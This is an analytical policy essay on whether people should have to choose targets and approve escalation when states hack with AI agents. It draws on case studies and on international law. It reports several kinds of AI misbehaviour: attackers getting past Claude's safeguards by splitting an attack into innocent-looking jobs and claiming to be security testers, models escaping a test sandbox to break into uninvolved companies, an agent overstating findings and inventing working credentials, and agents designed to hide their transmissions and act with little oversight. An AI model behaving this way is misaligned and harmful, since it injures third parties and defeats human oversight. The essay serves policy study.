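# Human control over AI agents in state hacking: writing the rule, applying it and showing compliance

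## State hacking, AI agents and the idea of a human-control rule

In an offensive cyber operation, a state or someone working for it enters another party's computers without permission, to spy or cause damage. Intelligence services and military cyber commands have run these operations for decades with teams of people who pick the victim, break in and move through the network using software tools. Some states have begun to hand most of these steps to AI agents. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, choosing each step based on what it has found so far.

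The best-known case of state hacking with an AI agent is a 2025 espionage campaign that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran largely through Claude Code, the coding agent of the US company Anthropic. The United States is also moving towards using AI agents in cyber operations. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the government promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defending and disrupting networks, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. In May 2026, Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* reported that the National Security Agency, which runs many US espionage campaigns, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos model. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, described documents that show the US Army trying to field autonomous agents to hack its adversaries.

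One proposed response is a human-control rule, which would regulate how states use AI agents rather than the technology itself. A state could build AI agents and hack with them, but a person would have to make two of the decisions. One is target selection, the choice of which organization, network, machine or account to break into or affect. The other is escalation, meaning any increase in the severity, reach or political weight of the operation, such as moving from spying to disruption. A decision is an authorization if an identified, responsible person makes it and it permits a stated action against a stated target.

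### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose an intelligence service wants to know a foreign government's position in trade talks. Officials first choose a target, which may be the trade ministry or a law firm that advises the ministry and guards its network less well. They weigh what the information is worth against the diplomatic damage if the victim notices. The team then carries out reconnaissance, studying from outside what systems the organization runs and who works there, and decides which weakness to pursue. Entry happens when the service first gets onto a machine it has no right to use. A team leader or someone more senior has usually approved the attempt, because from this point the victim can detect the intruder.

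The first machine a hacking team breaks into rarely holds the documents the team wants, so the team moves on to others. A password from one official's computer may give access to the ministry's archive. It may also give access to the network of a telephone company that serves the whole country, including its hospitals. In that case, a careful operator stops and asks a superior. A team therefore selects targets at the start and again whenever it could move onto a machine that belongs to somebody else.

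Staying hidden takes judgement too, about whether to slow down, go quiet for a month or leave. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, has been inside American critical infrastructure for at least five years. At the end, the team copies the documents it came for or, in other operations, alters data or shuts something down. People have traditionally decided what to take and whether to break anything.

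These decisions account for much of the time an operation takes. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, writes that single steps such as scanning a network are already very fast, but whole operations are slow because people and bureaucracies have to settle the operational and strategic questions. Lohn expects this to last as long as humans want to keep control of the agents that work for them. But Lohn also notes that a state may delegate such decisions to machines if it fears its rival has done so.

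Just Security argues that decades of hacking between rival states rarely led to serious escalation, in part because human operators were in charge and states could pause, redirect or abort operations. That is plausible but hard to test. Most of the hacking was spying, which governments largely tolerated, so the rarity of serious escalation may owe as much to the purpose of the hacking as to human control.

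### What an AI agent changes

Self-spreading malware, which hacks without a human at the keyboard, has existed since the 1980s, and states have used it. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, copied itself from machine to machine, checked each one for a particular piece of industrial control software, and did no damage where it did not find it. Its makers wrote that test before they released it. Prewritten behaviour can still go badly wrong. NotPetya, a self-spreading program from 2017, caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries, according to figures that Nayak and colleagues cite. But because the instructions were already written, a lawyer or commander could in principle have found out in advance what the program would do on a given machine.

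An AI agent has no such list of instructions. It reads what it finds on a machine and works out what to do next, and the same agent with the same goal may take a different route on another day. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes this as a shift from deterministic tools, which passively serve a human operator's intent, to non-deterministic agents that reason and adapt their tactics. This matters for a rule because nobody can approve an agent's conduct just by reviewing its code. A person can approve the goal, the boundaries, or particular steps as they come up.

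Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes an accident in the summer of 2026 in which AI models chose hacking targets that no human had selected. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of several models inside a sandbox, a sealed test environment. The models got out and broke into the systems of uninvolved companies, including the AI company Hugging Face, in pursuit of a narrow test task. The test was not a state operation, and OpenAI had tried to contain the models.

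Agents also work at machine speed. They save time mainly by doing slow technical work faster, such as finding a weakness in a program, and by not having to wait to consult a person. Lohn points out that AI will not make the fast steps much faster, since a file transfer already runs about as quickly as the network allows.

The larger change is probably in how many intrusions a state can run at once. Skilled operators are scarce, which limits the number of careful intrusions. Just Security cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment showing that Russian hacking in Ukraine became much less sophisticated within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as the initial technical resources ran out and operators fell back on cruder methods. Agents would loosen that constraint, and an attacker could use them against a whole sector, such as a country's energy companies, in parallel. Requiring a human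 decision at every step would then be difficult. Thirty simultaneous intrusions that each reach a new machine every ten minutes would produce 180 requests an hour, or one every twenty seconds.

### Spying, sabotage and war

An espionage operation copies information and leaves systems working, while an effects operation disrupts, alters or destroys data, systems or the things those systems control, such as a power station. Governments make this distinction themselves. For example, Just Security reports that a US presidential memorandum from summer 2026, which allowed private companies to carry out some operations against foreign criminal groups, named "cyber surveillance" and "cyber effects operations" as separate activities.

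Spying and sabotage operations can be identical up to the last stage, and a defender who finds an intruder in an electricity company's network often cannot tell which is intended. Lohn writes that spying campaigns will mostly remain easy to convert into damaging ones. In Lohn's view, even capturing an agent and establishing that it was built only to spy would give a defender little reassurance, because the attacker could usually send it new instructions. A human team needs an order to move from spying to sabotage, but an agent that already has access may only need to take a different next step, which is why proposals for a human-control rule single out escalation.

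International humanitarian law, the body of law on who and what a party may attack in war, applies only once an armed conflict exists. States have spied on and sabotaged each other's systems in both peace and war, but most state hacking is peacetime espionage. Lohn and Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) both describe states using cyberspace to compete below the level of armed conflict. A rule that covered only wartime attacks would miss most of this activity.

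Peacetime operations can still end in war. Lohn thinks that even if AI made each intrusion less likely to provoke a crisis, the total risk could rise with the number of intrusions, especially if the agents make mistakes. Just Security's greatest concern is an operation that spreads beyond its intended scope, or that the other side misreads as an attack on its nuclear command systems, before anyone has had time to explain.

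### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control people have over an automated system. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a supervising person stops it. With humans out of the loop, it acts and nobody can approve or stop it at the time.

Suppose the agent in the trade ministry finds a password for the telephone company. With a human in the loop, it stops and asks for permission. With a human on the loop, it reports that it is about to enter the telephone company's network and goes ahead unless the duty officer objects. With a human out of the loop, it goes ahead, and the officer may read about it in a log the next morning. The first two arrangements look alike as long as the officer is awake and attentive, but if no answer arrives, the agent waits in the first and proceeds in the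 second. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues for making inaction the default, so that an irreversible action cannot happen before it is authorized.

The same article would vary the degree of human control with the stakes. An agent might act alone when the action is minor and reversible, but it would need a person's explicit approval for anything that risks irreversible harm. The article's examples are physical weapons, but the idea also applies to hacking. Within one operation, an agent could read a directory on its own but need a person's approval to enter a new organization. A human-control rule takes this mixed form, putting a person in the loop for target selection and escalation and leaving the steps in between to the agent.

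Existing definitions do not quite fit that arrangement. Nayak and colleagues define an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that selects its own targets from a set and chooses its own actions, without a human approving each engagement in real time. They exclude any system in which a human authorizes each action against each target. An agent that may attack only the ministry a named official chose, but decides for itself how to get in, fits neither description fully.

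An agent hidden in a hostile network risks detection when it asks for human approval, because it has to send a message out and defenders look for such messages. Just Security describes "agentic implants", small AI models that sit on a compromised machine and make tactical decisions there without outside guidance. Google's threat researchers have already seen early versions. Armed forces have not settled where in the process a human should be involved. According to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026), Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank said in October 2026 that the command was constantly refining human oversight of AI. A person who approves every request unread still counts as being in the loop, so the debate on autonomous weapons has produced a stricter standard, meaningful human control, which requires human involvement to be informed, timely and effective.

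### Why regulate conduct

An arms control agreement can restrain research, development, production, fielding or use, as *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out. A capability-based limit applies to the earlier stages by restricting who may build, hold or transfer something. One step of this kind, which War on the Rocks examines as a test case, would be an agreement by the United States and China to declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size. A conduct-based rule applies to the last stage and governs how a state uses what it has.

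The argument for regulating conduct rather than weapons predates AI agents. Pleil (2024), in *Don’t sanction cyberweapons*, argues that a treaty can ban landmines but not computers or USB sticks, and that many hacking tools also serve defence. Her article draws on expert interviews published in Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023), *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*. Inspectors can count warheads, but Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* questions how anyone could count weapons that a state can regenerate without limit. Pleil would ban certain harmful acts instead, and Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* also favours rules on behaviour and outcomes. Nuclear policy has a similar idea in "behavioral arms control", which Nautilus Institute's *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* describes as focusing on actions that can lead to escalation.

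AI makes the dual-use argument stronger. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while its predecessor had managed two in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this. The skill came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. A limit strict enough to keep that skill out of AI models would also restrict the tools that ordinary programmers use to write and fix software.

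Limiting access to a model is more feasible than limiting its hacking skill, and Anthropic at first restricted Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers. But a human-control rule has to bind states, and the NSA was testing Mythos within weeks. Just Security considers a blanket ban on highly autonomous hacking agents unlikely to succeed because states stand to gain so much from them, and prefers guardrails on their use.

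The main drawback of the approach is that conduct is harder to observe than hardware. Attack code, as Lohn notes, does not show up in overhead imagery the way a missile silo does. Conduct rules in this field also have a poor record. In 2015, UN member states agreed on eleven norms of responsible behaviour, which RUSI's *UN Norms* still calls the high-water mark of those negotiations. The norms are voluntary, and Pleil acknowledges that states frequently violate them. Capability limits are also difficult to verify, although inspectors could at least visit a data centre. Each added measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, as War on the Rocks argues about training runs.

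Pleil's answer is attribution, or tracing an operation to the state behind it, which she considers increasingly feasible. That may be enough for a ban on harmful acts, because investigators who can show who shut down the hospital have shown the breach. Showing a breach of a human-control rule takes more than attribution, because two intrusions can leave identical traces in the victim's network even if an officer approved every target in one and nobody approved anything in the other. The evidence that would distinguish them is in the attacker's classified files.

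## How much humans decided in the operations known so far

Outsiders have twice seen part of an attacker's own records. Anthropic had the requests that a group of hackers sent to Claude Code in 2025, and the Israeli security company Dream obtained the working files behind an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026. No comparable American operation is known, but the US Army has published some of what it wants from a future hacking agent, and the general in charge of its cyber command has described how much freedom its current agents have.

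### The Claude Code campaign of 2025

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The report does not give the evidence for linking the group to the Chinese state.

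The hackers had built a framework around Claude Code that split an attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The framework, which the hackers controlled, kept track of the whole attack and moved it from one phase to the next.

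People still made four kinds of decision. An operator entered the target at the start. People approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation (using a weakness to break in), authorized the use of stolen credentials to reach further machines, and decided at the end which data to take and keep.

Anthropic does not give the number of these decisions, but it would be roughly 70 if people approved each stage once per victim. They would have entered 30 targets, approved at most 30 break-ins, and given perhaps ten more approvals for the handful of intrusions that succeeded. The number could be higher if operators approved stolen credentials one system at a time. Either way, it is tiny compared with the agents' activity, which peaked at thousands of requests, several per second.

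The best-known figure from the campaign, that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, measures effort, not decisions. An operator who spends two minutes approving a break-in does almost none of the work but makes the decision that a human-control rule is about. In one of two examples Anthropic gives, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing and carrying out an attack on it, while the human part took two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results carefully, but they probably couldn't have checked much in two minutes.

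The approvals also came later than the list of four decisions suggests. In the break-in example, Claude wrote an attack and confirmed that it worked before anyone approved exploitation. It tested the attack with a callback, in which the victim's system contacts a machine that the attacker is watching. The victim's server had therefore probably carried out an instruction from the attacker before the operator was asked for permission. In the database example, Claude logged in with stolen credentials, created a hidden account for later access and downloaded data before a person approved the final selection. The group could have described the first arrangement as human approval before exploitation and the second as human approval before data theft.

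Once inside a network, Claude mapped the internal systems, picked out valuable ones such as databases, and worked out which stolen credentials opened which machines. Anthropic's account of the human role here is not quite consistent. In one passage, people authorized the use of stolen credentials to move through the network. In another, they only reviewed the credentials and authorized access to "particularly sensitive systems". If the second is right, Claude moved onto ordinary machines without human approval. People chose the organizations in this campaign, but Claude chose many of the machines and accounts, which also count as targets under the definition used for a human-control rule.

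Still, the operators kept humans in the loop at several important points, though no treaty or published rule required them to. They may have done so to avoid wasting effort on invented findings or to limit the risk of detection, and their superiors may have required it. Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude, so it could not tell whether the person typing an approval was an intelligence officer, a contractor or someone with no authority to approve anything. It also could not see who had drawn up the list of 30 targets.

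### The Taiwan intrusion of July 2026

Dream's researchers recovered what SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes as the attackers' entire workspace, an archive of roughly 1,400 files. The attackers had built their system from two open-source agent platforms, Hermes and OpenClaw. The system ran up to eight agents at once, each with its own target or technique, in twelve waves over about four days. Because the attackers used open-source software, no single AI company was in the position Anthropic had been in a year earlier.

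The agents started from one government portal and found 21 connected systems, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. They compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Drawing on the Financial Times, Paganini (2026) reports in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* that the system switched tactics on its own when an approach failed.

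A person presumably chose the first portal, since somebody had to start the system and give it a target. *ИИ-агенты взломали 85 правительственных аккаунтов Тайваня за четыре дня* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news item on the attack, puts the human contribution very low, reporting that one phrase was enough to make the AI start hacking government portals. The phrase could have been a one-line order or a cover story like the one the 2025 hackers told Claude. If it was a cover story, we can learn little from it about who picked the targets.

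The operation then spread well beyond the portal. Tenable lists the national nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies, suppliers of government IT and a government email system among the places it reached. This may overstate what happened at the nuclear agency, because Al-Monitor (2026) reports only that the agents scanned it for vulnerabilities. Public accounts don't make clear whether a person told the agents to probe the nuclear agency and energy companies or whether the agents found them by following connections from the portal. The difference matters for a human-control rule because only in the first case would a person have decided to probe a sensitive sector.

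Observers also disagree about how autonomous the attack was. Dream's chief strategy officer, Amir Becker, called the level of autonomy unprecedented against a government target. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes it is the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government. But Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs described a "hybrid approach" in which hackers combined conventional operations with AI agents, according to a CNN story reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). Both sides have a stake in the question, since Dream, a security company, benefits from having discovered something new, and the ministry was assuring the public that the affected agencies had "handled" the incident, as AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports.

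The two descriptions are compatible if agents did nearly all the work within a wave and people stepped in between waves. Twelve waves in four days would have left time for that. But OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* reports that the agents themselves evaluated and improved successive attacks, which would have made human review between waves unnecessary. The evidence supports the claim that agents carried out most of the technical steps, but does not support the claim that humans made no decisions after the start.

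The link to China is weaker than in the 2025 case. Dream did not attribute the attack to any specific actor or group, and OODA Loop refers only to "a Chinese-language operator". An operator's language is a clue to who ran the attack, but it cannot establish whether they worked for a government, and an attacker could fake it to mislead investigators. The ministry said that the attacks came from overseas, and its statement did not mention China. Experts who suspect Chinese hackers may well be right, but the attack may turn out not to be a state operation, so the case is firm evidence only of what AI agents can do to a government.

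### What the US Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE

ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army programme in the documents Biddle described, would leave people less to decide than they had in the Claude Code campaign. Army Cyber Command is developing it with its own technology centre and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a defence nonprofit in Augusta, Georgia. The agent would move through a network by itself to find and "neutralize" a target. CFIC wrote on its public event page that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*.

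Biddle reports that a document answering vendors' questions describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. The document's examples of neutralizing a target are disabling it, completely or temporarily, and deleting it. Under a human-control rule these are effects operations, so the agent would take the most serious step of an operation as well as the routine ones.

People would make their main decisions before launch. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), relaying Biddle's article, says the Army could give the agents some initial "predefined triggers" that dictate what and where to attack, but that the same documents call for "Self-Directed Behavior". Stuxnet's makers also decided in advance which machines it would damage, but a trigger can leave more for an AI agent to decide. It could be as narrow as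 the serial number of a single server, or a description like "air defence systems on this network", which the agent would have to interpret. The Army has not published an example of a trigger.

Slides from an Army industry event in June 2026 give a short, hypothetical example of what the agent would do between launch and attack. Someone loads the software onto a laptop. It then "identifies other potential targets" on the same network and makes copies of itself adapted to an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC. The published descriptions of the slides include no approval between those steps, though a briefing for possible contractors might leave out a permission request. But each copy would put the agent on another machine that the slides call a potential target.

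Other parts of the design would make it hard for the agents to ask for permission. According to *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (Markovic, 2026), the agents should report back as little as possible, hide any transmissions they must make, and destroy themselves when done, ideally before the victim notices. They should also work on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. An agent on such a system may be unable to contact an officer, in which case either the officer approves the strike beforehand or nobody does. In Biddle's article, Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, also asked what path the agent would take to its target, since an adversary might be operating from inside an American water utility.

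How the Army would use the tool is still unclear. The call for proposals lists "minimal human oversight" as a technical requirement, so the agent must be able to run with little supervision, but a commander could still have to approve every mission in detail. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions, which included what it would do to prevent inadvertent damage.

The programme is also at an early stage. Companies submitted 65 short written proposals (white papers), and five companies presented to an assessment team in October. Stanciuc reports that the team chose one bid on 8 October 2026, with a statement of work and a contract still to follow. CFIC has not named the company. In the June slides, a prototype was planned for around 23 November, about six months after work starts. If the six months run from the choice of a contractor, the prototype is not due until about April 2027.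 On 20 October, Markovic wrote that it was not known whether the programme had produced a working tool.

### How the Army supervises its agents now

While this competition was under way, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, described a much more cautious practice. He told an Army conference on 12 October 2026, four days after the ECHOTRIBBLE selection, that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop". In August he had said that humans were responsible for all risk and that the command had not "turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

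The agents Eubank has described in most detail are defensive. Task Force Lexington, which the command set up in April 2026 with nearly a dozen people, trains them in a sandbox and then lets them into the Army's part of the Defense Department network. It has planned a Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends networks, made up entirely of agents. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that, according to Eubank, none of the agents had strayed so far. An agent that hunts for intruders in its owner's network has no foreign target to choose, so its record is weak evidence of how an offensive agent would behave. Ceder writes that the command also uses AI to attack networks, but there is no public account of what the AI does in those attacks or who approves it.

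"Human-in-the-loop" also seems to mean something looser in Eubank's command than an agent that waits for approval before it acts. Ceder reports that the teams of agents checked in with a human team every day, and Eubank described operators who check an agent's work, retrain it if necessary and then move on with it to the next task. In both accounts, people review work already done. An agent carrying out two operations a second, a modest rate for the Claude Code campaign, would complete more than 170,000 between daily check-ins. The Army's agents may be much slower or may need permission for particular actions. But from what Eubank has described, people approve tasks and inspect results, and it is not clear that they approve individual actions.

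The command has a procedure for giving agents more freedom. Staff watch an agent perform a routine task, and a governance board then decides whether it may do that task unsupervised. This is a human decision, but unlike approving a target, it authorizes a type of task, and no person then has to review each case. That may be sensible for sorting network logs. If the board did the same for entering foreign networks, a responsible person would have approved the practice without anyone approving the specific target.

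Army officials expect supervision to loosen. Eubank spoke of working out how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". One reason is speed. He said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. In Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), he warned that if AI only augmented humans, the Army would be "more behind than we believe". Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested in Breaking Defense that there might be "a different risk appetite" in a conflict than in peacetime. DefenseScoop reports that he also said agents in a project to automate cyber defence would respond to attacks with a human operator or "perhaps in the future, even autonomously". Eubank's warning and both of Pugh's remarks were about defence, where a slow response can mean losing the network. An attacker usually has more choice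 about when to act, so the argument from speed is weaker for offensive operations.

Eubank's statements and the ECHOTRIBBLE requirement are consistent. He was describing the present, and said so twice, while the requirement is for a tool that may not exist yet. A state could truthfully say that humans supervise all its agents today while paying for one designed to need almost no supervision.

### Who made which decisions

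There is little public evidence on how British, Israeli, Russian or Iranian services divide decisions between people and AI agents, and the evidence on China comes from outsiders. The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. The 2025 hackers used an American company's model, which let that company watch them, and the operators in Taiwan lost control of their files. A service that ran its own model on its own computers and kept its files safe would not appear in the table below, however much or little its officers decided.

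| Case | Who chose the target | Who approved each step up | Basis of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code campaign, 2025 | People chose the organizations; Claude chose many of the machines and accounts inside them | People approved the break-in, the use of stolen credentials (possibly only for sensitive systems) and the final choice of data | Activity on Claude, as analysed by Anthropic; nothing on the operators' superiors |
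| Taiwan intrusion, July 2026 | Presumably a person for the first portal; unclear for the later targets | Unclear | Attackers' files that Dream recovered; a statement by Taiwan's government, which calls the attack a hybrid |
| ECHOTRIBBLE, planned | People would set triggers before launch; the agent would find the machines | Unknown; the design leaves little room for approval during a mission | Public slides and event pages; vendor documents that Biddle obtained |
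| US Army Cyber Command's agents, October 2026 | No foreign target in the defensive work; unknown for offensive work | People review tasks, and a board decides which tasks agents may do alone | Eubank's public statements, with no outside check |

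## Whether existing law and military policy already require a human decision

No treaty in force expressly requires a person to choose the target of a cyber operation or approve its escalation. Lawyers disagree about whether the general rules on attacks in armed conflict imply such a duty. Most state hacking happens in peacetime, when international law offers little basis for one. Some national rules require officials to approve operations, but the best-known American policy on human judgment in the use of weapons excludes cyber capabilities.

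### Attacks in armed conflict

International humanitarian law limits attacks mainly through the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction means that a party may attack military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to apply the other two rules, such as checking that the target is military. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists these precautions. The United States has not joined the Protocol but accepts some of its rules as customary law.

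Suppose a commander wants an AI agent to disable an enemy's air defence network. Before the agent shuts down a server, a person or machine has to establish that the server runs air defences and not civilian air traffic control. If it runs both, the danger to airliners has to be weighed against the military gain. The facts needed to answer these questions may become available only once the agent is inside the network.

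The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must make these assessments. It argues in a 2019 paper, quoted in Jensen's *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), that the rules require "context-specific judgements" by those who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks, and it expressly applies this to cyber weapons. Article 57 gives the ICRC some support because it places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". There is also no way to measure what counts as "excessive", and lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the same information.

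Jensen, writing in the US Naval War College's *International Law Studies*, concludes that the law does not currently require human judgment in selecting and attacking targets. States have debated autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons without acknowledging such a requirement, and their views differ too widely to show that the law already contains one. Jensen also reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis but not requiring that a human do it. Machines may in future do that analysis as well as people or better. Jensen cites Israel's Harpy NG, a weapon that circles over an area a person has chosen and attacks radars that match set parameters.

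The point about states is persuasive but limited. Governments that disagree this much have not agreed on an express duty, but a general rule can still have implications they would rather not acknowledge. The argument from Article 57 is weaker when applied to AI agents, because it depends on machines becoming good enough and because Jensen excludes "cognitive" weapons, which arguably include an agent that reasons about what it finds. The Harpy is not a close precedent either, because a military radar can be identified by its signal, while a server that runs air defences may look much like one that runs a hospital.

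The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, since both require a person to decide to launch the attack and to have good grounds for believing it will be lawful. Neither clearly requires anyone to approve each target machine when the agent reaches it. A commander who has confirmed a particular server as the target has judged the attack's lawfulness in advance, but one who gives the agent only a general description of targets has left much of that judgment to the agent. Jensen would accept this if the agent were reliable enough, while the ICRC would want a person to be able to make the judgment.

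Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The treaty does not specify to whom it must become apparent. If the agent is working on an air-gapped system, as the US Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to be able to do, the agent may be the only one able to notice the mistake and stop.

### When a hack counts as an attack

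Most of these rules apply only to "attacks", which the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". An intrusion that copies files is not an act of violence, so the rules on distinction and proportionality would not apply to an agent choosing whom to spy on, even in wartime.

Sabotage is harder to classify. Suppose an agent wipes the software from a railway's dispatch computers, and engineers need two days to reinstall it. France's defence ministry said in 2019 that an operation is an attack if the targeted systems can no longer provide their service, even temporarily. Israel's deputy attorney general said in 2020 that an operation is an attack only if the attacker expects it to cause physical damage. The wipe would count as an attack under the French position but not under the Israeli one. A human-control rule that applied only to "attacks" would therefore leave out espionage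 and, for some governments, much sabotage. Article 57 contains a broader duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all "military operations", but that duty does not specify who must decide what.

Article 36 also requires states that have joined the Protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. For a hacking agent, lawyers would have to ask whether it can tell military systems from civilian ones and whether its operators can limit where it goes. This review is a human decision about the tool, though, and it comes before anyone has chosen a target. It also suits AI agents badly, because a new model, a new set of tools or a differently worded instruction could change an agent's behaviour, and the Protocol does not specify how much has to change before the weapon counts as new.

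The United States carries out such reviews under its own policy. A federal statute requires the Pentagon to report the results for cyber capabilities meant as weapons to the congressional defence committees every quarter, and to notify the committees within 48 hours of using such a capability as a weapon.

### Peacetime

In peacetime, a duty to have a person decide would need a basis outside humanitarian law. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force is unlikely to provide one. Deeks (2020) writes in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* that very few known cyber operations have done enough damage to count as uses of force. The ban also does not specify who must make the decision.

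The rule of sovereignty doesn't require a human decision either. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break, while France and many other states hold that it is. States that accept the rule generally look at an operation's effects on the victim's territory, such as whether systems stopped working or the intruder interfered with the functions of government. If one state's AI agent shuts down a hospital in another, the victim state has the same complaint whether an officer ordered the shutdown or the agent chose it without instruction.

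The rule against intervention protects a state's freedom to decide matters such as its political system and foreign policy. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that coercion is the essence of prohibited intervention. Copying a trade ministry's documents does not coerce anyone. Many lawyers also think that the state must intend to coerce. If an AI agent sent to copy voter records crashes the election system instead, there may have been no intent to coerce, and on that view the rule would not apply.

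The UN norms of 2015 have a similar weakness. One of them asks states not to conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or "otherwise impairs" it. If "intentionally" applies to both phrases, a state whose agent damaged a power company by mistake could argue that it had complied with the norm. The less its officers knew about what the agent would do, the stronger that argument would be. None of the eleven norms mentions human approval.

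A state can therefore break international law in peacetime through an AI agent's actions, but letting the agent decide does not in itself break these rules. Treaty text that would fill this gap has so far only been proposed.

### Who answers for what an agent does

A state cannot avoid responsibility by saying that a machine made the decision. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed articles on state responsibility that courts and governments widely treat as a statement of the law. Under these articles, the conduct of a state organ, such as an army or an intelligence service, is the conduct of the state. That conduct includes running an AI agent, even though the agent itself is not an organ.

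A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A government that told its agent to stay inside the trade ministry's network would therefore have little success arguing that the agent entered the telephone company's network against orders. It might instead call the intrusion a malfunction beyond its control. The articles excuse a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to comply, but not when the state assumed that risk. A state that released an agent because it could find its own way through a network would probably have assumed the risk that the agent would go somewhere unexpected.

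Contractors are a harder case. A private group's conduct counts as the state's if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Suppose an intelligence service pays a company to obtain documents from the ministry, and the company's agent breaks into the telephone network without being told to. The service could argue that it neither ordered nor controlled the break-in. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on how closely the break-in was tied to the job and how much control the service had over the operation. The same question arises when a human contractor goes beyond the job, but agents would probably make it more common because they take so many steps that nobody has specifically ordered.

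Autonomy complicates individual responsibility much more than state responsibility. War crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and an officer who approved an attack on a military server may not have known that the agent would move on to a hospital. A commander can also be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, but that doctrine assumes that the subordinates are people who can commit crimes. The victim's state could still demand reparation from the attacking state even if no individual had committed an offence. The law of war crimes does not apply in peacetime, when discipline within the service may be the only sanction available. Requiring an identified person to authorize each target would establish who had approved what, though it would not make that person criminally liable for everything that followed.

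### Directive 3000.09 and the cyber exclusion

The best-known national policy on these questions is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them.

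The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to hacking agents. Its list of exclusions begins with "Autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities," and it has had an exclusion of this kind since the first version in 2012. The directive covers "kinetic or non-kinetic" force, so the exclusion cannot have followed from a view that only physical force matters.

The directive does not explain the exclusion, but Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, explained it in his book *Army of None* (2018). The drafters expected that including cyber operations would involve so many more offices that they would probably end up with no policy at all. They did not consider autonomous cyberweapons unimportant. This explanation is plausible, but it does not show why the Pentagon kept the exclusion when it rewrote the directive in 2023.

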